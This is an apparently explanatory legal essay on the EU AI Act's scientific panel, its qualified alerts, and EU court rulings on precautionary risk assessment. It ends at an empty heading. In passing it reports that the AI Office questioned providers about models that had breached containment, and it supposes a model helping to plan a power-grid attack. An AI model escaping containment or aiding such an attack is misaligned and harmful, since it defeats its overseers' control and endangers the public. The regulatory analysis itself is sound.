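# The EU AI Act's scientific panel and its qualified alerts as scientific risk assessment

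## What is the scientific panel, and why does its status as a risk assessor matter?

The scientific panel is an advisory body of up to 60 independent experts. It helps the European Commission enforce the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that covers the most capable AI models. The Act, which dates from 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the companies that develop these models and call on them to withdraw a model from the European market. The panel cannot impose fines or bans, but it can send the Commission a formal warning about a particular model, called a "qualified alert" in the Act.

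These warnings could carry weight because EU courts expect scientists to have assessed the risk before an authority restricts a product, AI or otherwise, whose harm is unproven. The panel is the Act's only body of independent experts, so a company that challenges a restriction in court is likely to ask what the panel found and how.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act explain that a model becomes a system once somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. Large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, are the typical example. The full definition, on the Commission's *Article 3* page, excludes models used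 only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market.

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, providers of general-purpose models must generally prepare technical documentation, information for the firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A smaller group of providers, whose models carry systemic risk, has heavier duties.

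The legal definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, through the many products that other firms build on the model. In November 2026, for example, panel members discussed cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control over models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

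The Act is precautionary here, because the effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a risk can count as systemic before anyone has come to harm. The standard also changes, since a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission acknowledged that the set of models with systemic risk would change over time and said that a handful of companies were developing them.

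Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act starts with the amount of computation used in training, which providers can count. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. A floating-point operation is roughly one arithmetical step on a number with a decimal point, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to complete that many.

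A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model below the threshold can still be classified as presenting systemic risk if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act sets out criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters (the values that a model adjusts in training), the size of the dataset and the number of registered users (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

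The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. Crossing it mainly affects the provider, which must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model can be classified as having systemic risk under the presumption without anyone having estimated how likely any particular harm is or how bad it would be.

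### Who does what

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Under the Act, every reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. An alert to the AI Office therefore goes to the institution that will decide what to do about the model.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends its meetings without a vote, according to the European Commission's *Article 65* page. The AI Office must inform the Board before it acts on a qualified alert.

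The panel is distinct from the Advisory Forum, although both give the Commission expert advice and both took office in June 2026. The Forum is much larger, and its members have a stake in the rules and speak for different interests, including those of companies, civil society groups and academics. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency and itself a permanent member, counts five permanent members and 174 others, from more than 700 applications. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* records that the Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one to represent its commercial views and one its non-commercial views.

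Panel members sit in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members and sets a renewable two-year term. It also requires at least four-fifths of the members to be nationals of EU countries or of the three other countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), with no more than three from any one of these countries. The Commission's published list has 60 members, of whom 49 are nationals of these countries. The other 11 include the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in academia, and the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

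The panel has no staff of its own. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat. After consulting the panel's chair, the Commission may appoint one member as rapporteur to lead a given task and two others as contributors.

### The panel's tasks

Article 68(3) of the Act sets out what the panel is for. In the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces, the tasks come down to these:

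- alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks at EU level from general-purpose models;
- helping to develop methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks (standard tests), along with other tools and templates;
- advising on classification, above all on whether a model belongs among those with systemic risk;
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, the regulators that police products in each member state, when they ask for help or when a case crosses borders;
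- supporting the AI Office in the "Union safeguard procedure", through which the Commission settles disputes over national measures against an AI system.

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. A majority of the panel must adopt the alert before it is sent. The panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk.

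This list does not include the words "risk assessment". The panel's job is to advise, support, contribute and alert. On its web page about the panel, the Commission says the members advise on the "assessment of the impacts and risks" of general-purpose models, but a description on a website does not confer a legal function. The Act does not call the panel a risk assessor, so if it is one in the sense that matters to a court, that is because of what it does and how it works.

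### From the Act to the first enforcement powers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though its parts apply from different dates. On 7 March 2025, the Commission adopted the implementing regulation, which sets the panel's rules. The call for experts ran from 16 June to 14 September that year. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, independence from any AI provider, and expertise in a relevant field. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) gave examples of relevant fields, including model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity and the measurement of computation.

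The obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, while the call was still open. The article that establishes the panel applied from the same day, but the panel had no members until 1 June 2026, when the Commission appointed all 60. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments. The members then put forward Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as chair, and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Under the implementing regulation, the panel only recommends people for these posts and the Commission appoints them. By November 2026, both men were presenting the panel's work to the Advisory Forum under those titles.

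The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, had taken effect on 27 July. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, but did not delay these powers. The Commission can now demand information from a provider, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce a risk. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As its strongest measure, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

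It is hard to predict how often the Commission will use the harsher powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the technical compliance dialogue the AI Office's "first tool of choice". This is in effect a conversation between the Office's staff and the provider's, and formal powers are for cases where it is not enough.

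### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

The precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act against a risk before science has settled whether the risk is real or how serious it is. It depends on a distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it.

Risk assessment is a scientific judgement of how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. The AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Risk management is deciding what to do about a risk, which is a political decision because science cannot settle how much risk people should accept. Suppose that algae spread across a bathing lake in July, and the laboratory needs four days to find out whether they are toxic. The biologist who took the sample can already assess the risk by reporting that, say, one in three blooms that look like this one turns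 out to be toxic, and that the toxin can make a child very ill. The mayor has to decide whether to close the beach for the weekend, weighing a possible poisoning against the loss of a hot weekend at the lake and the café's income.

A mayor who closes a beach before the laboratory reports is acting on the precautionary principle if the decision rests on what a biologist knows, even if the biologist is still unsure. A neighbour's dislike of the water's colour would not be enough. EU courts make a similar distinction, and since the *Pfizer* judgment of 2002 they have expected the science behind a precautionary measure to come from experts who are excellent, independent and open about their work.

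Under the AI Act, the Commission decides how to respond to risks, but it is less obvious who assesses them scientifically. Providers must assess the systemic risks of their own models and know those models better than anyone, but they also sell them. The AI Office can evaluate models itself, but it belongs to the Commission, so the same institution would be both assessing the risk and deciding how to respond. The remaining candidate is the panel, whose members are outside experts and whose qualified alerts require only a "reason to suspect". According to the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, these alerts are meant to trigger follow-ups such as investigations, which suggests that much of the scientific work may still remain to be done when the panel votes.

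Not every enforcement case requires a scientific risk assessment. For example, the Commission can fine a provider for refusing to hand over documents without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But if it restricts a model because of what the model might do, before anyone has proved harm, it is unclear whether anyone has done the scientific assessment that EU courts expect. That prospect is no longer remote, since in autumn 2026 the AI Office was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment.

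## What do EU courts require before a precautionary measure?

Most of the requirements come from two judgments that the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, delivered on 11 September 2002. It is the lower of the EU's two main courts. In each case, a manufacturer argued that the EU had banned its animal-feed antibiotic without a proper scientific basis, and lost. The judges also set out what science an authority needs before it acts on an unproven risk, and later courts have kept most of what they wrote.

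### Virginiamycin and the Danish ban

For decades, farmers added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to the feed of poultry, pigs and other livestock so that the animals would gain weight faster and reach slaughter sooner, on less feed. Pfizer Animal Health was the only company in the world that made the drug, at a factory in Rixensart, Belgium.

Virginiamycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called streptogramins, and doctors give other members of the family to people. Few patients received them in the late 1990s, but they were a possible last resort against some dangerous hospital infections if the main treatment, vancomycin, stopped working, and resistance to vancomycin was already growing. Bacteria that become resistant to one antibiotic can also become resistant to its relatives. The worry was that resistant bacteria or their genes might pass from farm animals to people and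 make streptogramins less effective when hospitals later needed them. According to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002), both sides accepted that nobody had yet proved this for streptogramins.

Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed from 16 January 1998. EU law allowed a member state to do this temporarily if new information pointed to a danger, and Denmark relied on a report by its State Veterinary Laboratory. Scientists had found the resistance gene satA in bacteria from animals and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. But it admitted that Danish doctors did not use streptogramins at the time, so there was no serious threat to public health yet.

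The Commission asked the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), an advisory committee of independent scientists, to assess the Danish evidence. In its opinion of 10 July 1998, SCAN disagreed with Denmark and concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health there. The committee saw no new evidence that resistance had moved from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. Danish monitoring had not detected any case of the vancomycin-resistant bacterium at issue, and the human drug pristinamycin had not become less effective in France and the United States, where farmers and doctors both used streptogramins. SCAN shared the general concern about resistance genes in livestock, but it wanted figures on how much resistance transfers before anyone attempted a full risk assessment. It was confident that no harm would come in the meantime.

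A week later, Denmark's representative told a meeting of member states about a new experiment on the transfer of the satA gene between strains of a gut bacterium in live rats. Denmark argued that the results supported the idea that resistance could pass from animals to people under natural conditions. In October, Denmark asked SCAN to reconsider. SCAN replied in one sentence on 5 November that the study added no new information.

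On 17 December 1998, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. The regulation allowed farmers in countries without their own ban to keep using them until the end of June 1999, and required the Commission to review the matter before the end of 2000 in the light of new research. The Council had acted against the advice of the EU's expert committee.

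### Why Pfizer lost

Pfizer challenged the ban in court in January 1999. It first asked the court's president to suspend the ban until the case was decided. The president refused, holding that the need to protect public health outweighed Pfizer's economic interests, as the Court of Justice of the European Union reported in *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999). The ban therefore remained in force for the three years the judges took to decide the case.

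Pfizer, in the main case, and Alpharma, in the second, accused the EU institutions of pursuing "zero risk" and putting political expediency ahead of objective science, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). Pfizer's best argument was SCAN's opinion. The EU's own experts had found no immediate risk, which called into question the Council's basis for banning the product.

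The court held that SCAN only gives advice. As Segnana explains in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the judges saw the committee's job as giving the institutions a reasoned analysis of the facts so that they could take an informed decision. An institution may reach a different conclusion, but it must then give reasons at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. The judges found that the Council had met this condition, relying mainly on parts of SCAN's own analysis but drawing a different conclusion from them.

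The use of the rat study was harder to justify, because the institutions did not have a proper opinion on it from SCAN. The court held that SCAN's one sentence did not count as an opinion, since the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure and had given no reasons on which the institutions could base their position. The Council and the Commission replied that the Standing Committee, a body of member-state representatives that votes on the Commission's drafts, had examined the study. The court rejected this argument because the Standing Committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The institutions could do without a proper opinion only in exceptional circumstances. The court found that such circumstances existed, because the institutions knew enough from SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments to take the study into account.

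The court cited three studies that linked virginiamycin in feed to resistance in people. Pfizer objected that none of them was conclusive, but the court said the institutions did not have to wait for more research. It gave weight to the fact that resistance, once established, is virtually irreversible. Pfizer also pointed out that the infections in question mainly affected patients with weak immune systems. The court replied that protecting such patients was a legitimate aim.

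### Alpharma and the missing opinion

Alpharma made bacitracin zinc, another of the four banned antibiotics, but the Council had no expert opinion on that product to disagree with. The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) explains why. Sweden had asked the EU to withdraw several antibiotics, including bacitracin zinc, and the Commission put the request on SCAN's agenda in February 1998. SCAN declined to deal with it, saying it was a matter for the Scientific Steering Committee, which advised the Commission on questions that crossed several fields. The steering committee was preparing a general report on antibiotic resistance, but the Commission did not expect its first conclusions until May 1999. The Council banned bacitracin zinc in December 1998 without an opinion on it from either committee.

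The court did not accept SCAN's refusal as an excuse. It held that an institution could not rely on organisational difficulties among its own departments and committees to excuse not carrying out as thorough an assessment as possible. The Commission could have set SCAN a deadline and used an accelerated procedure. The court also held that urgency in general was no excuse, and cited the mad cow crisis as an example. When a British committee warned on 20 March 1996 of a possible link between the cattle disease and a fatal human brain disease, the Commission consulted its own experts, who gave recommendations two days later and again two days after that.

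The Council also tried to rely on the Standing Committee, whose members had scientific experts to advise them. The court said that this committee was a political body, whatever its members' qualifications. The short reports of its meetings contained no structured scientific analysis. Because the committee's work was unpublished, it would have failed the transparency requirement even if it had been excellent.

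Alpharma still lost. The institutions had SCAN's opinions on three of the other antibiotics. They also had reports by the World Health Organization, a European conference in Copenhagen and several national bodies, some of which mentioned bacitracin zinc by name. The court saw no reason to doubt that the two international documents rested on the best scientific data then available, since many scientists had contributed to them. It accepted that the Council could reason about antibiotics used both as growth promoters and as human medicines as a class, without first obtaining an opinion on each one.

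### The five requirements

The two judgments do not contain a numbered checklist, but their reasoning comes down to five requirements.

1. The authority must base its measure on as thorough a scientific risk assessment as the circumstances allow. A full assessment has four steps: identifying a hazard, describing it, estimating how far people are exposed to it, and combining these into a judgement of the risk. For virginiamycin, this would have meant knowing what resistance could do to patients, and also how often resistant bacteria reached people and with what result. If the data are too poor for that, the authority may still act, and quickly if necessary.
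2. The experts must meet the standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The court took these words from the Commission, which had used them when it reorganised its scientific committees in 1997. The 2002 judgments say little about what makes an individual expert independent, a point that later rulings on conflicts of interest address. They are clearer on transparency, which requires publication.
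3. The risk must be more than hypothetical, although nobody has to prove it conclusively. Mere conjecture that no one has verified scientifically is not enough. The available data must give the risk adequate support, even if they leave its existence and extent uncertain.
4. The authority must obtain an opinion from the scientific committee set up for the purpose at EU level. This applies even where the legislation makes consultation optional, as it did for SCAN. An authority may do without the opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity.
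5. An authority that departs from the committee's opinion must give specific reasons of a comparable scientific level. It must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, including the reasoning that led the committee to its conclusions.

The fourth requirement is probably looser than it sounds. In the softer wording of the court's press release, an authority needs the committee's view unless it can ensure that it is acting on an equivalent scientific basis. In both cases the judges found that the committee should normally have given an opinion, but they upheld the ban even though it had not given a proper one on the point at issue. The missing opinion concerned one new study in Pfizer's case and the whole product in Alpharma's. An authority with good evidence from elsewhere therefore has some room to act without the committee's opinion.

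It has less leeway on the first requirement, because the court did not let anyone else's work replace the EU's own assessment. National and international reports could inform that assessment, but the bodies that wrote them had different remits and did not have to decide for the EU. The institutions still had to put the evidence together and judge what it meant for the product they wanted to ban.

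### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The court left the political institutions to decide how much risk people should accept, because science cannot settle that question. Even a perfect risk assessment would therefore not have determined whether the Council should ban virginiamycin. The court described the decision as setting the probability and seriousness of harm beyond which society should no longer tolerate a product. Authorities may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might be delayed. They must aim for a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest technically possible. They may not aim for zero risk, since nobody can prove that a feed additive will never do harm.

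The court's other reason was that the Commission is democratically accountable to the European Parliament, while the members of a scientific committee answer to no electorate. Weimer and Pisani quote the court's statement in *Pfizer* that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." In their reading, the court was careful to preserve political discretion, within legal limits, when the science is uncertain.

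In *Alpharma*, the court uses "risk assessment" broadly to include the political choice of an acceptable level of risk, but insists that this choice must not be confused with the scientific work. In its press release, the court distinguishes a scientific component from a political one, which it calls "risk management".

### How closely do judges check the science?

Where an institution has had to evaluate complex scientific facts, a court looks for a manifest error of assessment, a misuse of powers or a decision that clearly goes beyond the institution's discretion. The court may not replace the institution's view of the facts with its own. It judges the decision by what the institution knew or should have known at the time, so a study published a year after a ban does not affect whether the ban was lawful.

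In practice, this leaves an authority considerable freedom. If two sound studies disagree and the authority prefers one for a stated scientific reason, a court will not normally overturn that choice. A company challenging the measure has a much better chance if the authority misread the dose in the study it relied on, or overlooked a factor on which the result depended.

The court recognised that this freedom was a risk to companies, since a precautionary ban based on incomplete knowledge can seriously harm a business. It therefore required a thorough assessment based on excellent, independent and transparent advice, which it called "an important procedural guarantee" against arbitrary measures. Judges cannot determine whether resistance genes move from pigs to people, but they can check whether the institution asked the right committee, whether the committee gave reasons and whether anyone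 responded to those reasons.

### What later judgments kept and changed

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, soon applied similar rules to member states. Italy had suspended trade in foods made from certain genetically modified maize. In September 2003, the court ruled in *Monsanto* (C-236/01) that a state could use the safeguard clause in EU food law as a precaution, even though the products had reached the market lawfully. The state first needed a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed, and it could not rely on unverified suppositions.

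*Gowan* (C-77/09), decided in 2010, concerned fenarimol, a fungicide that some scientists suspected of disrupting hormones. The Commission had approved it only for a short period and a few uses, although experts disagreed about the extent of the risk. The Court of Justice upheld the restrictions and stated the test in terms that later judgments repeat. An authority must first identify the possible harm and then assess the risk comprehensively, using the most reliable data and the latest international research. If the results remain insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, but real harm is still likely should the risk materialise, the authority may restrict the product. Its measures must be objective and non-discriminatory.

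*Bayer CropScience* (C-499/18 P), decided in 2021, suggests that this wording is only slightly more demanding than that of 2002, although "comprehensively" sounds like more than "as thorough as possible". Bayer had challenged limits that the Commission had imposed on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, to protect bees. The Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal, holding that nobody could demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, since the science is then uncertain by definition.

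Paulini's *Fact or fiction* recounts that *Blaise* (C-616/17), from 2019, arose after prosecutors in Ariège, France, charged a group of people with entering a shop and damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller. The accused relied on the precautionary principle in their defence, and the French court asked whether the EU's pesticide rules complied with it. One complaint was that applicants supply the safety studies on their own products. The Court of Justice found nothing wrong with that in itself. The applicant must show that a product is safe, and the authorities must also consider other evidence and may not automatically give the applicant's studies more weight.

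In these four judgments, the EU courts kept the core of the 2002 test. They said less about which committee an authority must consult, partly because modern EU laws usually name the expert body and its task. The General Court added one risk management requirement in a 2018 case about another insecticide, fipronil. It annulled restrictions because the Commission had not compared their cost with that of doing nothing, which its own guidelines on precaution required it to do.

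### Titanium dioxide and the experts' own mistakes

*Pfizer* concerned an institution that disagreed with its experts, whereas in the titanium dioxide case the Commission had followed its experts and they had made a mistake.

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, medicines, food and toys. In 2016, a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a substance presumed to cause cancer when people inhale it. The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Risk Assessment preferred a weaker category, "suspected" of causing cancer, and in 2019 the Commission adopted that classification for certain powders. Manufacturers and users of the pigment sued. The classification describes a hazard and is not a precautionary ban, but the case shows how closely judges will examine an expert committee's work.

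The dispute centred on one experiment, known as the Heinrich study, and the density of the particles in it. Fine particles of titanium dioxide tend to clump together, and the gaps in a clump make it take up more room in a lung than the same weight of solid material. This matters because overloading the lungs with dust may be enough to cause tumours, whatever the dust is made of. In 2022, the General Court found that the committee had not properly considered density when it interpreted the study. Chambers' *Titanium dioxide General Court strikes down classification as human carcinogen* explains that the Commission made the same error by relying on the committee's opinion. The court annulled the classification.

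France and the Commission appealed. Mondaq's *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification* reports that Advocate General Ćapeta, a legal adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended in February 2025 that the court overturn the annulment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025) reports that the judges instead dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. They said the lower court, the General Court, should not have decided for itself whether the committee had chosen an appropriate density value, because that was a scientific question. But they held that the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account.

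So a judge may ask whether the experts considered clumping, but may not tell them what number to use. Antoine Bailleux, commenting on the ruling, thinks such distinctions reveal the Court of Justice's reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error. He has a point, since it is hard to decide that a factor was relevant without forming some view of the science. Still, the distinction helps a company challenging a measure, because the company only has to show that the experts left out something that mattered, not that they reached the wrong answer.

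### Legislation and decisions about one product

The judgments above concern different kinds of measures, which affects how far they apply to a new case. In *Blaise*, the Court of Justice considered whether legislation creating a general system for approving pesticides respected the precautionary principle. It would have intervened only if the legislature had made a manifest error in designing the system. Lawmakers designing such a system have to balance health, the environment and trade for products that may not exist yet, so they do not have to assess each one.

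*Pfizer* and *Alpharma* fall in between. The Council had adopted a regulation that applied to every maker, seller and user of the four antibiotics. Being the world's only producer of one of them did not by itself entitle Pfizer to challenge the regulation. Pfizer could sue because the ban had cut short the renewal of its product's authorisation, a procedure in which it had procedural rights. The court also held in *Alpharma* that the right to a hearing, which protects a person when an authority takes action against them, does not extend to legislation, so the manufacturers could not rely on it.

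A decision addressed to one company is easier to challenge. The company can go straight to court, and it normally has a right to a hearing before the authority decides. The authority also has to justify its treatment of that particular product, and if it once allowed the product, it may have to explain what has changed. In the *Artegodan* case (T-74/00), decided in November 2002, the Commission had ordered the withdrawal of certain appetite suppressants in 2000, after taking a more favourable view of them in 1996. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00, T-76/00* reports that the Commission and its medicines committee admitted using strictly identical data both times. They had not changed their view of the acceptable risk either, and the court annulled the decisions. The court also found that the Commission lacked the power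 to adopt them, and the annulment was upheld on that ground in a 2003 appeal.

Under *Artegodan*, judges can also check an expert opinion without redoing the experts' work. The opinion must contain reasons, and a reader must be able to follow how its scientific findings lead to its conclusions.

The manifest error limit on judicial review applies to both general rules and individual decisions. But weak reasoning is easier to detect when an institution singles out one product. A Commission order to restrict one AI model would be such a decision, so *Artegodan* is in some ways a closer guide than *Blaise*.

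### Can an institution simply choose its science?

The judgments did not fully answer the manufacturers' charge that the institutions had put political expediency ahead of science. Under them, the Council could depart from SCAN's opinion against the ban, SCAN's dismissal of the rat study did not count as an opinion, and reports by other bodies were enough for bacitracin zinc, on which SCAN had given no opinion. A sceptic could conclude that the EU must consult its experts but will win in court whatever they say.

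Segnana defends the court, arguing that requiring an institution to answer an opinion at the same scientific level ensures that every decision has a scientific basis that others can check, whether or not the institution follows its committee. He adds that when science cannot settle whether a risk is real, scientists should not decide whether society should accept it.

The second part of this reply is convincing, but it does not fully answer the objection. The Council and SCAN disagreed about what the evidence showed, including whether the rat study added anything, as well as about how much risk to accept. What the evidence showed is a question for scientists. The better defence is that SCAN gave the court very little reasoning to assess. The institutions had to answer the reasons in its July opinion, but its November statement gave none. An expert committee that wants its view to bind the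 institutions in practice has to give reasons, because judges can compare them with the institutions' own reasons but have little basis for assessing a bare conclusion.

National governments also have less freedom to choose which scientific advice to follow. *Risk assessment in the European food safety regulation* presents *Commission v France* (2001) as a conflict between national and European scientific authorities. After the EU lifted its ban on British beef, France kept its own on the advice of a French agency that was less convinced than the EU's scientists that the beef was safe. France largely lost the case, and could not use its own experts' advice to avoid an EU decision.

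Courts may be unable to fix some of the problem. *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, an article on how EU judges handle scientific uncertainty, argues that because of the judges' institutional limits, better control of expert decisions should be sought outside the courts, through transparency, inclusiveness and accountability. It predicts that the same difficulty will soon arise again in the regulation of AI systems.

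## How does a suspicion become a qualified alert, and what must the AI Office do with it?

In the *Pfizer* case, the court gave weight to SCAN's reasoned opinion but not to its one-sentence reply. Under the AI Act, the panel can use a qualified alert to give the AI Office its own reasoning about a particular model. Article 90 sets out the grounds for an alert and its minimum contents, and the implementing regulation adds the procedure. They leave some questions to the panel's rules of procedure.

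### Who can start an alert?

Under Article 7 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, panel members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative. They do not need the Commission's permission, and the regulation sets no minimum number of members for this step.

Only the panel can issue an alert. An engineer or a charity outside the panel can send evidence to a member or directly to the AI Office. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models.

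Members can gather evidence at a hearing with outside parties. If at least three members want one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so if a hearing is about a single model, its provider could learn that an alert is coming. A rapporteur may also ask the provider for information through the Commission, but members who start an alert themselves have no rapporteur unless the Commission appoints one.

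They are also unpaid, since the Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. It reimburses members' travel and, where the secretariat agrees, their living expenses. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) gave applicants the same rule. One advantage is that no member can earn a fee by deciding to raise an alert. But a serious alert could take weeks of testing and drafting, and the AI Office, which receives the alerts, decides which of the panel's work is paid.

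### The two grounds

The panel may issue an alert about a concrete risk or about a model's classification. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the first ground covers a model that "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The article does not define these words. On an ordinary reading, the panel must be able to name the harm and explain how the model could contribute to it, so a general fear that AI is becoming too powerful would not be enough. A problem confined to one town would not be at Union level, although a model on sale throughout the EU will seldom cause only local problems.

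This ground covers any general-purpose model, including one that nobody has classified as presenting systemic risk. Its wording does not include "systemic", but the word appears in the article's title and in Article 68's description of the panel's task. The panel's alert would therefore be easier to defend if the risk it described also fitted the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The classification ground covers a model that meets the conditions of Article 51, the article on which models count as presenting systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, on a law firm's website, reproduces the Act's explanation that alerts should make the AI Office aware of models that may belong in this category. The panel does not have to point to any particular harm. It could rely on different kinds of evidence:

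- The training computation passed 10^25 floating-point operations, but the provider did not tell the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives providers two weeks to do so, counted from when the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.
- A model trained with less computation matches the most advanced models on benchmarks.
- The model has equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII, such as its number of parameters or registered users.

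The reference to Article 51 is partly circular. One of that article's two conditions is a Commission decision that the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, and the panel has no reason to alert the Commission to its own decision after it has already been made. Recital 163 has a more workable version, in which the panel suspects that a model meets the criteria that *would lead to* classification.

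### How strong must the suspicion be?

For either ground, the panel needs only "reason to suspect", which is a low standard of evidence. Members do not have to show that the risk is probably real or estimate its probability. But they need a reason they can write down, because an alert must be "duly reasoned" and describe the relevant facts. One well-documented test in which a model helped to plan an attack on a power grid would probably be enough, even if nobody had yet repeated it, but an anonymous rumour about the same model probably would not.

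Other parts of the Act use stronger wording. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added rules on the AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. A national authority that wants the Office to look into one of these systems needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" an infringement, and the Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" non-compliance before it opens an investigation. The panel's standard looks lower than either. However, another paragraph of the same law lets a national authority send what seems to be the same kind of request when it only has "reason to suspect" non-compliance. The lawmakers may not have chosen these phrases very carefully, and a court might not read much into the differences.

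A low standard makes sense for a warning whose purpose is to start an investigation. If the panel had to prove the risk first, it would need the test results and company documents that the investigation is meant to obtain. But a poorly supported alert could hurt a provider that has done nothing wrong. The regulation deals with this mainly by requiring a majority vote, which is needed, according to its recitals, because of an alert's possible implications for the provider.

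Under Article 90, the panel "may" issue an alert when it has reason to suspect a risk, so it can lawfully wait for better evidence.

### The text and the vote

An alert must contain at least a point of contact at the provider, a description of the facts, the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what its members have found out themselves. Article 90 refers here to the provider of a model "with systemic risk". This wording fits badly with the classification ground, where the model's status is still in doubt, but it is unlikely to stop the panel from using that ground.

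The alert then needs the votes of "at least a simple majority of the members". Since the text refers to the members, not to those present or voting, a full panel of 60 needs 31 votes in favour, and staying away has the same effect as voting no. If 20 members do not take part, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 40 votes, more than three-quarters. "At least" makes a simple majority the minimum, and the panel may add more specific procedures, perhaps including a higher threshold.

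The regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. It is unclear whether the panel can adopt an alert this way. Silent approval would make it much easier to collect 31 votes from busy people, but harder to present the result as the considered view of 31 experts. The better reading seems to be that an alert needs active votes, because the regulation demands "a decision" by the majority.

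The panel cannot settle this point alone, because it adopts its rules by simple majority but needs the secretariat to propose them and agree to them. The AI Office jointly runs the secretariat, so it can influence the rules for the alerts it receives. The regulation requires the rules to be published. On 5 November 2026, the European Commission's page about the panel included the declarations that members sign, but no rules of procedure.

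### What the AI Office must do

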